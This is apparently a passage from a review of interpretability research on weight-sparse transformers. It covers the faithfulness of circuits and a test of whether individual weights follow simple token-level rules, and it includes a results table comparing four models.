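*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the full model computes. A search for parts that can do a task while the rest of the model is frozen may well find a method that the full model doesn't use. This objection applies less to the bracket errors, because they occurred in the full model.

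In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test single weights on general text instead of on chosen tasks. They remove a weight, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. On new text, they then restore the weight only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and restoring it in those places lowers it by 0.0003, the rule recovers 75% of the effect. A rule passes if it reliably recovers at least 75%, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

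| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the clearest evidence about dense connections, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of stories. In other comparisons, the sparse model can be much wider than a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights, so the extra width could explain part of its advantage.

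Most of the rules are simple, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". In one neuron that responds to numbers, different incoming weights had rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that rules about nearby tokens can't express some properties, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. So some of the 85% of weights that failed the test in Gao and colleagues' model may have a simple description that this method can't find.
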